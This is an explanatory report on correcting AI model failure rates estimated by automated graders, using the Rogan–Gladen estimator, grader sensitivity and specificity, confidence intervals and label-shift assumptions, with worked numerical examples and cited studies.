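# Correcting failure rates on a new model with a grader's old sensitivity and specificity

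## What do a grader's error rates measure?

A model's failure rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable. Companies that build or use AI models want this number for every version they consider. For example, they may want to know how often an assistant quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, and whether a new version does so less often. An exact count would require a careful person to read every output, which hardly anyone can afford, so an automated grader does most of the reading and makes some mistakes. An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs, and in which direction, can correct the count with simple arithmetic. But the corrected count can be wrong if the model has changed and the grader's mistakes were recorded only on the old one.

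### Why evaluators reuse old labels

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance. Code can do the scoring, for example by running a program's tests, and so can people or another model. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the last case, in which a developer prompts a separate model to grade the outputs of the model under development. In this report, the grader is automated, usually a language model, and gives each output one of two verdicts, failure (a "flag") or pass.

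Human review is still the standard for checking such a grader, but it is slow. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), research assistants took about four hours to grade 48 open-ended answers to specialised biology questions, or about five minutes an answer. At that pace, 10,000 outputs would take one person more than 800 hours. The assistants were non-experts, and in several comparisons an automated grader matched or beat them using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

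Useful labels are even scarcer when failures are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that labelled sets are usually imbalanced, because nobody knows which outputs fail until someone labels them, and that examples of rare behaviour such as safety violations are costly to collect. If one output in a hundred fails, a thousand labelled outputs will include about ten failures.

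According to Anthropic, when a new model comes out, teams with automated evaluations can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic also says that occasional human review is enough once a model grader agrees closely with human experts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, observe that evaluators collect human labels in advance because of the cost, then leave them fixed while new test data keep arriving. Applying one set of labels to several models saves labelling time and money, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The evaluator can therefore end up with ten thousand grader verdicts on the new model and no human labels for it.

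### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

The old labels form a calibration set, a collection of outputs that each have both a human label and a grader verdict. The evaluator uses this set to estimate two error rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the grader flags an output that truly fails, and its estimate is the share of failures in the set that the grader flagged. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that the grader passes an output that is truly acceptable, and its estimate is the share of acceptable outputs in the set that the grader passed. A grader can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a grader that flags every output has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

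"Truly" means in the judgement of careful human reviewers. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or settle disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand, but Dev and colleagues caution that human graders make errors too. Both rates are also averages. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 might catch nine in ten failures of every kind, or it might catch all failures except one kind that makes up a tenth of the total. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that a single pair of rates blends easy and hard cases.

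Youden's J, which Fiedler traces to Peirce in 1884 as well as to Youden in 1950, combines the two rates into one number:

J = Se + Sp − 1

J is the rate at which the grader flags failures minus the rate at which it flags acceptable outputs. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0 flags both groups equally often, so the share of outputs it flags is the same whatever the true failure rate is, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026).

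A grader can have high overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, and still have a poor J. When 1% of outputs fail, a grader that passes everything is right 99% of the time and has a J of 0. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. In their data, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that passed every answer would have been right about 81% of the time.

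Papers differ on which outcome they call "positive", which changes what sensitivity and specificity mean. This report treats failure as positive, as do Shen and colleagues and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Noisy but Valid*, just as medicine treats disease as positive. Lee, Fiedler and Choi treat a correct output as positive, so their sensitivity is this report's specificity, and their accuracy is one minus the failure rate. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images, Choi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.844 and a false-positive rate of 0.402 for GPT-5.5 as a grader. With failure as positive, its specificity is 0.844 and its sensitivity is 0.598. J is 0.442 either way, because relabelling the classes only swaps sensitivity and specificity.

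### From failure rate to flag rate

Write φ for the failure rate and p for the flag rate, the share of outputs that the grader marks as failures. A share φ of all outputs fails, and the grader flags a fraction Se of those. The remaining share, 1 − φ, is acceptable, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of it. Adding the correct flags to the false ones gives the flag rate:

p = φ·Se + (1 − φ)(1 − Sp)

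Suppose calibration on an old model gave Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.98, so J = 0.88. The new model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 fail. The evaluator is trying to estimate this 1% failure rate. Assume for now that the grader errs on the new outputs at exactly its old rates.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
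| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 2.88% of outputs, nearly three times the failure rate. Even with a specificity of 0.98, it wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 acceptable outputs, more than the 90 it correctly flags among the 100 failures.

Collecting the terms in φ turns the equation into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·φ

The line starts at 1 − Sp, the share of outputs the grader would flag from a model that never failed, which is 2% in the example. It rises with slope J, so, as Collot and colleagues point out, any true difference between two failure rates appears in the flag rates multiplied by J. If the failure rate drops from 4% to 1%, a fall of 3 percentage points, the flag rate drops from 5.52% to 2.88%, a fall of 2.64 points. The distortion is much larger in proportional terms, with failures falling by three quarters and flags by just under half.

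Subtracting φ from the flag rate shows which way the raw count errs:

p − φ = (1 − φ)(1 − Sp) − φ(1 − Se)

On the right stand the false flags minus the missed failures. When failures are rare, there are many acceptable outputs to flag by mistake and few failures to miss, so the raw count is too high. When failures are common, the balance tips and the raw count is too low. The two kinds of error cancel at one failure rate only:

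φ* = (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

The example grader's crossing point is a failure rate of 0.02 / 0.12, or 16.7%. At a true failure rate of 50%, it would understate the rate by flagging 46% of outputs. Lee and colleagues work through a weaker grader, with Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.90 in the failure coding, whose crossing point is a failure rate of 25%.

"Low" therefore means low relative to the crossing point, which can be close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that monitored AI agents handling transactions in a live product and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.98 has a crossing point of 2.4%. If its specificity were perfect, the crossing point would be zero, and the raw count could overstate the failure rate only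 by chance.

### Why not reuse precision?

An evaluator might instead summarise the old calibration set by its precision, the share of flags that are right. Anyone who has to read through the flags cares about this number, and reusing it looks easy: multiply the new model's flags by the old precision to get the number of real failures among them. The method breaks down even when the grader behaves exactly as before. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags,

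precision = φ·Se / p

and φ appears in both the top and the bottom. Here is the example grader on 10,000 outputs at two failure rates:

| | 4% fail | 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 400 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 360 | 90 |
| False flags | 192 | 198 |
| All flags | 552 | 288 |
| Precision | 65% | 31% |

The number of false flags barely changes, since almost all outputs are acceptable in both columns, while the number of correct flags drops to a quarter. If the old model failed 4% of the time, the grader's precision on it was 65%. An evaluator who applied that precision to the new model's 288 flags would expect 188 of them to be real failures, but only 90 are.

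In medicine, it is well known that a test's precision, the share of its positive results that are correct, depends on how common the disease is. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe a blood test for tuberculosis in cattle with a sensitivity of 0.909 and a specificity of 0.965. On a farm with an estimated infection rate of 0.96%, an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected. A grader in Collot and colleagues' paper had a sensitivity of 0.76, a specificity of 0.85 and a precision of 0.32 on a labelled set where 8.3% of the outputs were violations. If half the outputs had been violations, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of about 0.84.

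Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem. Sensitivity is the fraction of failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the fraction of acceptable outputs that it passes, so changing only the sizes of the two groups changes neither rate. If a new model failed a quarter as often but in the same ways, the grader's sensitivity would still be 0.90. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the flag-rate equation for φ, therefore uses these two rates. Using it with old rates assumes that both still hold on the new model's outputs.

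A grader's error rates aren't fixed properties of the grader, even though they don't depend on how many outputs fail. Lewis and Torgerson call the accuracy of a diagnostic test "a population specific parameter" and say that people often overlook this. They note that a test good enough to serve as the reference standard in one population may not be good enough in another whose members have been exposed to different pathogens.

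## How does the Rogan–Gladen estimator correct a failure rate?

The correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers often use screening tests to estimate how common a disease is. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of this, and they supplied the adjustment that is now named after them. According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen also held that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, so that someone with the disease is more likely to test positive than someone without it. For a grader, this means that Se is greater than 1 − Sp, or that J is above 0.

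### Solving for the failure rate

The estimator comes from rearranging the flag-rate equation:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·φ

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides leaves p + Sp − 1 = J·φ, and dividing by J gives the estimator:

φ̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The hat in φ̂ marks an estimate. In the running example, the grader flags 2.88% of the new model's outputs, so φ̂ = (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1.0%, which matches the true rate.

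The grader flagged 288 of 10,000 outputs. If no output had failed, it would still have flagged about 200, which leaves 88 flags to explain. An output that fails has a 0.90 chance of being flagged instead of a 0.02 chance, so each failure adds 0.88 flags on average, and it takes 100 failures to add 88 flags.

Shen and colleagues write the same formula with the false-flag rate, 1 − Sp, in place of specificity:

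φ̂ = (p − false-flag rate) / (Se − false-flag rate)

In this form, the flag rate would be 2% for a model that never failed and 90% for one that always failed. The corrected rate is how far the flag rate lies between those two values, as a fraction of the distance. A flag rate of 2.88% is one hundredth of the way from 2% to 90%, so the corrected rate is 1%.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The evaluator estimates p, Se and Sp as proportions in samples, so another sample would give slightly different values. The sample sizes are n, the number of new outputs the grader has marked; m_F, the number of labelled failures in the calibration set; and m_P, the number of labelled passes in that set, which are outputs that human reviewers found acceptable.

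The delta method, a standard approximation, converts small errors in the inputs into an error in φ̂. It uses the slope of φ̂ with respect to each input, which is how far φ̂ moves when that input changes slightly and the other two stay put:

| Input | Slope of φ̂ |
|---|---|
| Flag rate p | 1 / J |
| Sensitivity Se | −φ / J |
| Specificity Sp | (1 − φ) / J |

The effect of an error in sensitivity is proportional to φ, because sensitivity applies only to the outputs that fail. Specificity applies to the rest, so the effect of an error in it is proportional to 1 − φ, which is close to 1 when failures are rare.

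A share s counted in m independent cases has a variance of s(1 − s)/m. Multiplying each variance by the square of its slope and adding the results gives

Var(φ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + φ²·Se(1 − Se)/m_F + (1 − φ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m_P ] / J²

Edwards and colleagues attribute this formula to the 1978 paper too. If the evaluator knew Se and Sp exactly, only the first term would remain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a large-sample version of the result, which requires that the calibration outputs be independent of the outputs under assessment and that J not be zero.

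Suppose the calibration set in the example has 200 labelled failures, of which the grader flagged 180, and 500 labelled passes, of which it wrongly flagged 10. The standard error of the corrected failure rate, which is the square root of its variance, is then 0.73 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, giving 1.0% plus or minus 1.4 points.

| Source | Sample | 95% margin from this source alone | Share of variance |
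|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10,000 graded outputs | ±0.37 points | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 200 labelled failures | ±0.05 points | 0.1% |
| Specificity | 500 labelled passes | ±1.38 points | 93% |
| All three | | ±1.43 points | 100% |

Every assumption holds here, since the grader errs on the new outputs at exactly its old rates. Yet the evaluator can't tell a model that almost never fails from one that fails 2.4% of the time, because the estimate of specificity is based on only ten false flags. If the grader had happened to flag 13 of the 500 passes, Sp would have been 0.974 and the corrected rate 0.3%. If it had flagged seven, the corrected rate would have been 1.7%.

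Grading more outputs would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 1.4 points. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 8,700 labelled passes. Using the same 700 labels on a random sample of the new model's outputs would give a margin of about 0.7 points.

The same problem occurs in medical studies. Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The validation study they used had 221 people with HIV but only 32 without it, one of whom tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on those 32 people.

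Comparing two models is easier if Se and Sp are the same for both, because the false-flag rate cancels out of the difference. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, makes this point about its own comparison of two samples. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the earlier drop in the flag rate from 5.52% to 2.88% gives an estimated fall of 2.64 / 0.88 = 3.0 points in the failure rate, with a margin of about 0.6 points. An evaluator can therefore be confident that the new model fails less often while having little idea how often it fails. However, a small difference in specificity between the models could invalidate that conclusion.

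### A better interval

The plain interval in the example runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, so it includes negative values, which are impossible for a failure rate. The plain interval can also be far too narrow. If a calibration set has 30 passes and the grader wrongly flags none of them, the estimate of Sp is 1 and the formula assigns no uncertainty to it.

In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested several intervals on about 1,000 simulated data sets for each of 1,000 combinations of sample sizes, disease prevalence and error rates. A good 95% interval should contain the true prevalence in about 95% of data sets. Rogan and Gladen's interval fell well short, as did three others that treat the estimates of sensitivity and specificity as exact. A Bayesian interval, which starts from a uniform distribution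 over possible prevalences and updates it with all the data, came close to 95%, as did an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014.

Lee and colleagues recommend the Lang–Reiczigel interval for automated graders. It begins by adding a few imaginary cases to each sample, which pulls extreme shares slightly towards the middle. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the adjusted inputs are

p′ = (n·p + z²/2) / (n + z²)

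Se′ = (m_F·Se + 1) / (m_F + 2)

Sp′ = (m_P·Sp + 1) / (m_P + 2)

This amounts to about two extra flags and two extra passes among the graded outputs, and one extra right verdict and one extra wrong verdict in each labelled class. Putting the adjusted inputs into the estimator gives φ′. The interval is then

φ′ + d ± z·√V′

where V′ is the variance formula with the adjusted inputs and the enlarged sample sizes, and d is a small shift of the centre:

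d = 2z²·[ φ′·Se′(1 − Se′)/(m_F + 2) − (1 − φ′)·Sp′(1 − Sp′)/(m_P + 2) ]

Finally, the evaluator cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1.

In the example, Se′ is 0.896, Sp′ is 0.978 and φ′ is 0.81%. The shift of −0.03 points puts the centre at 0.78%, and the margin is 1.5 points. With negative values cut off, the interval runs from 0% to 2.3%, almost the same as the plain interval. The adjustments matter more for small calibration sets.

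Lee and colleagues checked the interval in simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, for a grader with Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.90. It contained the true failure rate about 95% of the time at every rate they tried. An interval around the raw count almost never did, except at a few rates. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader to estimate how often each of six models won. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In these tests, each model's calibration labels came from its own answers.

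### How to split the labels

Since the two labelled classes contribute so unequally, 200 failures and 500 passes is a poor use of 700 labels. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for graders whose Se and Sp are both close to 1:

m_F / m_P ≈ [p / (1 − p)] · √[(1 − Se) / (1 − Sp)]

The rule assigns more labels to the class that is more common among the new outputs and to the class on which the grader errs more. Here passes are more common, but the grader errs five times as often on failures. That error rate multiplies the ratio of failures to passes by √5, or 2.24, but the flag rate is so low that p / (1 − p) is only 0.030. The resulting ratio is 0.066, or about 44 failures and 656 passes, which would reduce the margin from 1.43 points to 1.27. To apply the rule before Se and Sp are known, Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of, say, ten labels in each class.

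Evaluators can't always choose the split between passes and failures. A random sample from a model that fails 4% of the time has 24 passes for every failure, so 200 failures would come with about 4,800 passes. Labelling only the outputs that the grader flagged would spoil the estimate of sensitivity, because every failure reviewers found would be one that the grader had caught, and the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

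### When the raw count is closer

The raw flag rate has little variance but is biased. Correcting it leaves little bias but adds variance. The two rates can be compared by their mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. In the example, the raw rate is too high by 1.88 points and the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.73 points, so the correction is worthwhile. The correction would not be worthwhile with fewer than about 70 labelled passes.

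The correction can also increase the error when there are plenty of labels. At the example grader's crossing point, a failure rate of 16.7%, the raw rate has no bias to remove. Its typical error there is 0.37 points, compared with 0.83 points for the corrected rate. With 200 labelled failures and 500 labelled passes, the raw rate has the smaller mean squared error at any true failure rate from about 11% to 23%. An evaluator who doesn't know the true failure rate can't be sure it falls in that range.

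Epidemiologists have found this trade-off in related problems. *Does It Always Help to Adjust for Misclassification of a Binary Outcome* (2005) uses simulations based on data about farm injuries to study logistic regression, a method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to risk factors. Adjusting for errors in the outcome reduced the bias but increased the variance, sometimes enough to raise the mean squared error. Greiner and Gardner likewise warn in *Application of diagnostic tests in veterinary epidemiologic studies* (2000) that uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity often limits such adjustments.

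Estimating Se and Sp also biases the corrected rate slightly, but this is usually the smaller problem. Lee and colleagues' approximation implies that, for a grader whose Se and Sp are both 0.60, about 30 labels split equally between the classes are enough to make the corrected rate less biased than the raw one.

### Where the formula breaks

Dividing by J magnifies every sampling error. The factor is only 1.14 for the example grader, but it is 2.3 for GPT-5.5 as a grader on MMMU-Pro, where J was 0.442. Fiedler notes that a small J makes the correction unstable and can widen the interval sharply. For example, a grader with Se = 0.30 and Sp = 0.80 has a J of 0.10, and with the same 200 and 500 labels and a true failure rate of 1%, its margin would be about 36 percentage points.

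At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, and more data can't fix that. Edwards and colleagues point out that the estimator still works when J is clearly negative, because a test that does consistently worse than chance is still informative. The difficult case is a J so close to zero that the calibration set can't show whether it is positive or negative. *Beyond survivorship bias* advises reporting the uncertainty in that case and warns against discarding the simulated samples in which J is zero or negative. If the resulting interval is too wide to be useful, the evaluator should report that and not treat it as evidence that there are no failures.

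The corrected rate can be impossible even with a good grader. When J is positive, the corrected rate is negative if the flag rate is below 1 − Sp, and above 1 if the flag rate exceeds Se. In the example, 15 false flags among the 500 labelled passes would put Sp at 0.97 and the corrected rate at −0.1%. Chance alone would produce 15 or more false flags in about one in twelve calibration sets. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, 4% of the estimates fell below 0 or above 1, although this share depends on the simulation settings.

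Analysts usually truncate impossible estimates, reporting 0 for anything negative and 1 for anything above 1. This gives a valid proportion but hides the impossible value, which is a warning sign. A truncated 0% doesn't mean that the model never fails, and the upper end of the interval is more informative. Flor and colleagues found that in the data sets with impossible estimates, the Bayesian estimate, which always lies between 0 and 1, had errors more evenly spread around zero.

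An impossible estimate may also mean that the error rates are wrong for the outputs being graded. Flor and colleagues give the example of an Australian survey of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, that reported uncorrected rates. Correcting them for the test's stated accuracy would have given two age groups a negative prevalence. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to correct the rates until someone has clarified the test's accuracy.

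How far the flag rate falls below the false-flag rate helps to show whether a negative estimate is due to chance or to incorrect error rates. The example grader's false-flag rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.63 points. A flag rate of 1.5% on a new model would give a negative estimate but could easily be due to chance. A flag rate of 0.5% would be more than two standard errors too low, and would suggest that the grader's specificity is higher on the new model's outputs than on the old ones.

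### Counting shared criticisms in peer review

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the estimator to find out how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They took human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, split them into single criticisms and formed 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two criticisms in each pair were similar. The positive class is a similar pair rather than a failure, but the arithmetic is the same.

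The calibration set had 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so Se = 0.871, Sp = 0.968 and J = 0.84. These are the results for criticisms by different reviewers:

| Pair | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| Human and AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

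The correction nearly halves the rate for two humans and leaves the rate for two AI models almost unchanged. The AI models' rate is close to this grader's crossing point of 19.9%, where its false positives and false negatives cancel. AI models appear to repeat each other about three and a half times as often as humans do before the correction, and about six times as often after it.

The interval for two humans reaches zero even though it is based on 19,901 pairs. Kim and colleagues calculated it with a bootstrap of 10,000 rounds. In each round, they resampled the papers, drew new values of Se and Sp to reflect the small calibration set, and set negative results to zero. The estimate of specificity depends on three errors in 94 pairs, and six errors would have brought the corrected rate for two humans down to zero.

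The correction is largest for pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers, but the calibration set contained no such pairs. It had 85 pairs from two AI reviewers and 79 from an AI and a human. Kim and colleagues call the transfer of error rates to human pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". There is some reason to doubt this assumption. Among the dissimilar calibration pairs, 29% were near misses, in which both criticisms addressed the same part of the paper but objected to different things. GPT-5.4 classified only about 9% of the dissimilar human pairs as near misses. If near misses cause most of GPT-5.4's false positives, its specificity on human pairs is higher than 0.968, and the true overlap between humans is higher than 3.4%.

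### A grader that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* describes a grader that checked 100 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, it flagged none of the 100 conversations and missed all 23 defects. With p = 0 and a positive J, the corrected rate is (Sp − 1) / J, which is zero or negative whatever the values of Se and Sp. Truncation turns it into 0%.

The cause was mostly how the verdict was computed. A language model scored each conversation for quality and noted suspected bugs, but its scores had no effect on the pass-or-fail verdict. That verdict changed to "fail" only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The language model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and all 220 passed. For defects of this kind, the verdict's sensitivity was close to zero. If its specificity was perfect, J was also close to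 zero, and the correction amounts to dividing zero by zero.

The paper concludes that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate, which is correct when sensitivity may be zero. A grader with a known sensitivity of 0.2 and perfect specificity would provide a little information. Zero flags from it in 100 conversations would be compatible with an underlying flag rate of up to about 3.7%, and therefore with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

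For graders that flag at least something, the paper works through a hypothetical flag rate of 10%. With a sensitivity between 0.18 and 0.22 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1, the corrected failure rate ranges from 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough guide, partly because nobody had measured the specificity. The sensitivity was also the share of recurring defect patterns that the grader caught, whereas the formula needs the share of individual failures. The paper estimates that about 200 human-labelled conversation turns would be enough to measure both rates properly.

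## What does adjusted classify-and-count assume about label shift?

Machine-learning researchers also reached the Rogan–Gladen formula, while trying to use classifiers built on one dataset to estimate how common each class was in another, unlabelled dataset. In their papers, they specify what must stay the same between the two datasets for the formula to give the right answer.

### Quantification

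Quantification means estimating how common each class is in a batch of items, rather than deciding the class of each item. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, treated quantification as a separate problem from classification because class frequencies change after the classifier is built. An evaluator who wants a failure rate, and doesn't need to know which outputs failed, has a quantification problem.

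The simplest method, classify-and-count, runs the classifier on every item and reports the share it labels positive. For a grader, that share is the raw flag rate. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, quotes Forman's remark that the count is right whenever false positives and false negatives balance. An evaluator might therefore tune the grader until its errors balance on the old model's outputs, and then trust the raw count.

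A grader's false positives and false negatives cancel at only one failure rate. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 whose errors balance at the old model's 4% failure rate would flag 131 of the new model's 10,000 outputs if 100 of them failed. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, concludes that unadjusted counting can work if the classifier's errors balance on the old data and the class frequencies are the same or nearly the same in both datasets. But an evaluator who knew that the failure rate had barely changed would have little need to estimate it. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, describes this as a Catch-22, because an accurate count needs a classifier suited to the new class frequencies, which the count is meant to find.

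Forman's remedy, adjusted classify-and-count, subtracts the classifier's false-positive rate from the raw share and divides the result by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For a grader, the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp and the true-positive rate is Se, so this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, traces the formula to at least the 1960s, before Rogan and Gladen's paper. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, list "black-box shift estimation" and "the confusion matrix approach" as other names for the method. According to Chow, the researchers working on "quantification" and those working on "label shift" seemed largely unaware of each other.

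### Three or more classes

The correction also works for graders with more than two verdicts. Suppose a grader sorts outputs into passes, minor failures and severe failures. Its error rates on labelled outputs form a confusion matrix, in which each column gives the verdicts on one true class:

| | True pass | True minor failure | True severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded pass | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
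| Graded minor | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Graded severe | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Each row gives an equation for the share of outputs that receive that verdict. For the bottom row, it is

share graded severe = 0.01·(true passes) + 0.10·(true minor) + 0.80·(true severe)

where the terms in brackets are shares of all outputs. The three rows give three equations for the three unknown shares. In matrix notation, with q for the verdict shares, C for the confusion matrix and π for the true shares,

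q = C·π, so π̂ = C⁻¹·q

If 90% of the new model's outputs are passes, 8% are minor failures and 2% are severe failures, the grader reports 87.2%, 9.5% and 3.3%. It overstates severe failures by about two thirds, because many of its "severe" verdicts fall on passes and minor failures. Inverting the matrix removes these:

severe failures = 1.284 × 3.3% − 0.182 × 9.5% − 0.006 × 87.2% = 2.0%

For two classes, Lee and colleagues show that inverting the matrix gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Inversion divides by the matrix's determinant, which is J in the two-class case, so J must not be zero. With more classes, the equivalent requirement is that the matrix be invertible. A grader that treated minor and severe failures identically would not meet this requirement, since no amount of data could separate the two.

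The number of error rates to estimate also grows with the number of classes, from two for two classes to six for three and 30 for six. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with scores on a six-point scale from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The simulated grader favoured the middle of the scale, and they estimated its confusion matrix from 200 labelled papers. Averaged over ten runs, the grader put 312 papers in the "weak accept" class when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. For "weak reject", the raw count was about 22 papers too high, but the corrected count was about 20 too low. The reported standard errors imply that the corrected counts for these two classes typically varied by about 37 papers from run to run. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare classes or restricting the form of the matrix, for example by assuming that the grader confuses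 only neighbouring scores.

### Label shift and covariate shift

As Tasche points out, no method can infer the new class frequencies without some assumption that links the new data to the old. In the running example, the grader flags 2.88% of the new model's outputs. That flag rate alone doesn't determine the failure rate, which would be 1% if Se is still 0.90 and Sp is still 0.98, 3.2% if Se is still 0.90 but the grader has stopped flagging acceptable outputs, and zero if Sp has fallen to 0.971.

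Quantification researchers usually assume label shift, which some call prior probability shift. The classes may become more or less common, but the outputs within each class keep the same distribution:

P_new(output | true class) = P_old(output | true class)

"Output" here includes the prompt, because the grader's verdict can depend on it too. Chow gives the example of a disease that is more common in one region than another. Sick people in one region have similar temperatures and heart rates to sick people in the other, and the same is true of healthy people. Only the proportion of sick people differs. For a language model, label shift would mean that the new model's failures look like a random sample of the old model's failures, and its acceptable outputs look like a random sample of the old model's acceptable outputs.

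Covariate shift reverses the roles. The mix of outputs changes, but any given output is as likely to be a failure as before:

P_new(true class | output) = P_old(true class | output)

To compare the two, suppose that answers differ only in being long or short. The old model failed on 12.4% of long answers and 0.4% of short ones, or 4% overall. The new model fails 1% of the time, which could happen in either of these ways:

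| Per 10,000 answers | Old model | New model, label shift | New model, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 3,000 | 2,803 | 500 |
| Long answers that fail | 372 | 93 | 62 |
| Short answers | 7,000 | 7,197 | 9,500 |
| Short answers that fail | 28 | 7 | 38 |
| Share of failures that are long | 93% | 93% | 62% |
| Share of long answers that fail | 12.4% | 3.3% | 12.4% |

Under label shift, long and short answers both fail about a quarter as often as before, and most failures are still long answers. Under covariate shift, long answers fail at the same rate as before, but the new model writes far fewer of them.

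An estimator that works under one kind of shift can be badly wrong under the other. Under covariate shift, applying the old failure rates to the new numbers of long and short answers gives 500 × 12.4% + 9,500 × 0.4% = 100 failures, which is correct. Under label shift, the same calculation would give 376 failures, or 3.8% instead of 1%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is correct under label shift, but its accuracy under covariate shift depends on the grader.

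### The invariance assumption

Label shift concerns the outputs, whereas the correction uses only the grader's error rates. Sensitivity connects the two, because it is an average over all the outputs that fail:

Se = Σ P(flag | output) · P(output | failure)

The first factor is how likely the grader is to flag a particular output, which stays the same if nobody changes the grader or its instructions. The second factor is how often that output occurs among the model's failures, which stays the same under label shift. Sensitivity therefore doesn't change, and neither does specificity, by the same argument applied to acceptable outputs. Moreo and colleagues use the general form of this result, which is that if the distribution of outputs within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them.

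The correction itself needs only the conclusion of that argument:

P_new(flag | failure) = P_old(flag | failure)

P_new(flag | acceptable) = P_old(flag | acceptable)

Adjusted classify-and-count assumes that the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same on the new model's outputs as on the old model's. This invariance assumption is weaker than label shift, because the outputs within a class can change as long as the grader's average error rates don't. In the covariate-shift column, for example, suppose the grader flags 90% of failures and 2% of acceptable answers, whatever their length. Label shift doesn't hold, because the new failures are more often short, but Se and Sp haven't changed and the corrected rate is exactly 1%.

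Now suppose that the grader's sensitivity does depend on length. On the old model, it caught 346 of the 372 long failures but only 14 of the 28 short ones, so its overall sensitivity was still 0.90. More of the new model's failures are short, and the grader's overall sensitivity on them is 0.77. If specificity stays at 0.98, correcting with the old sensitivity and specificity gives a failure rate of 0.85%.

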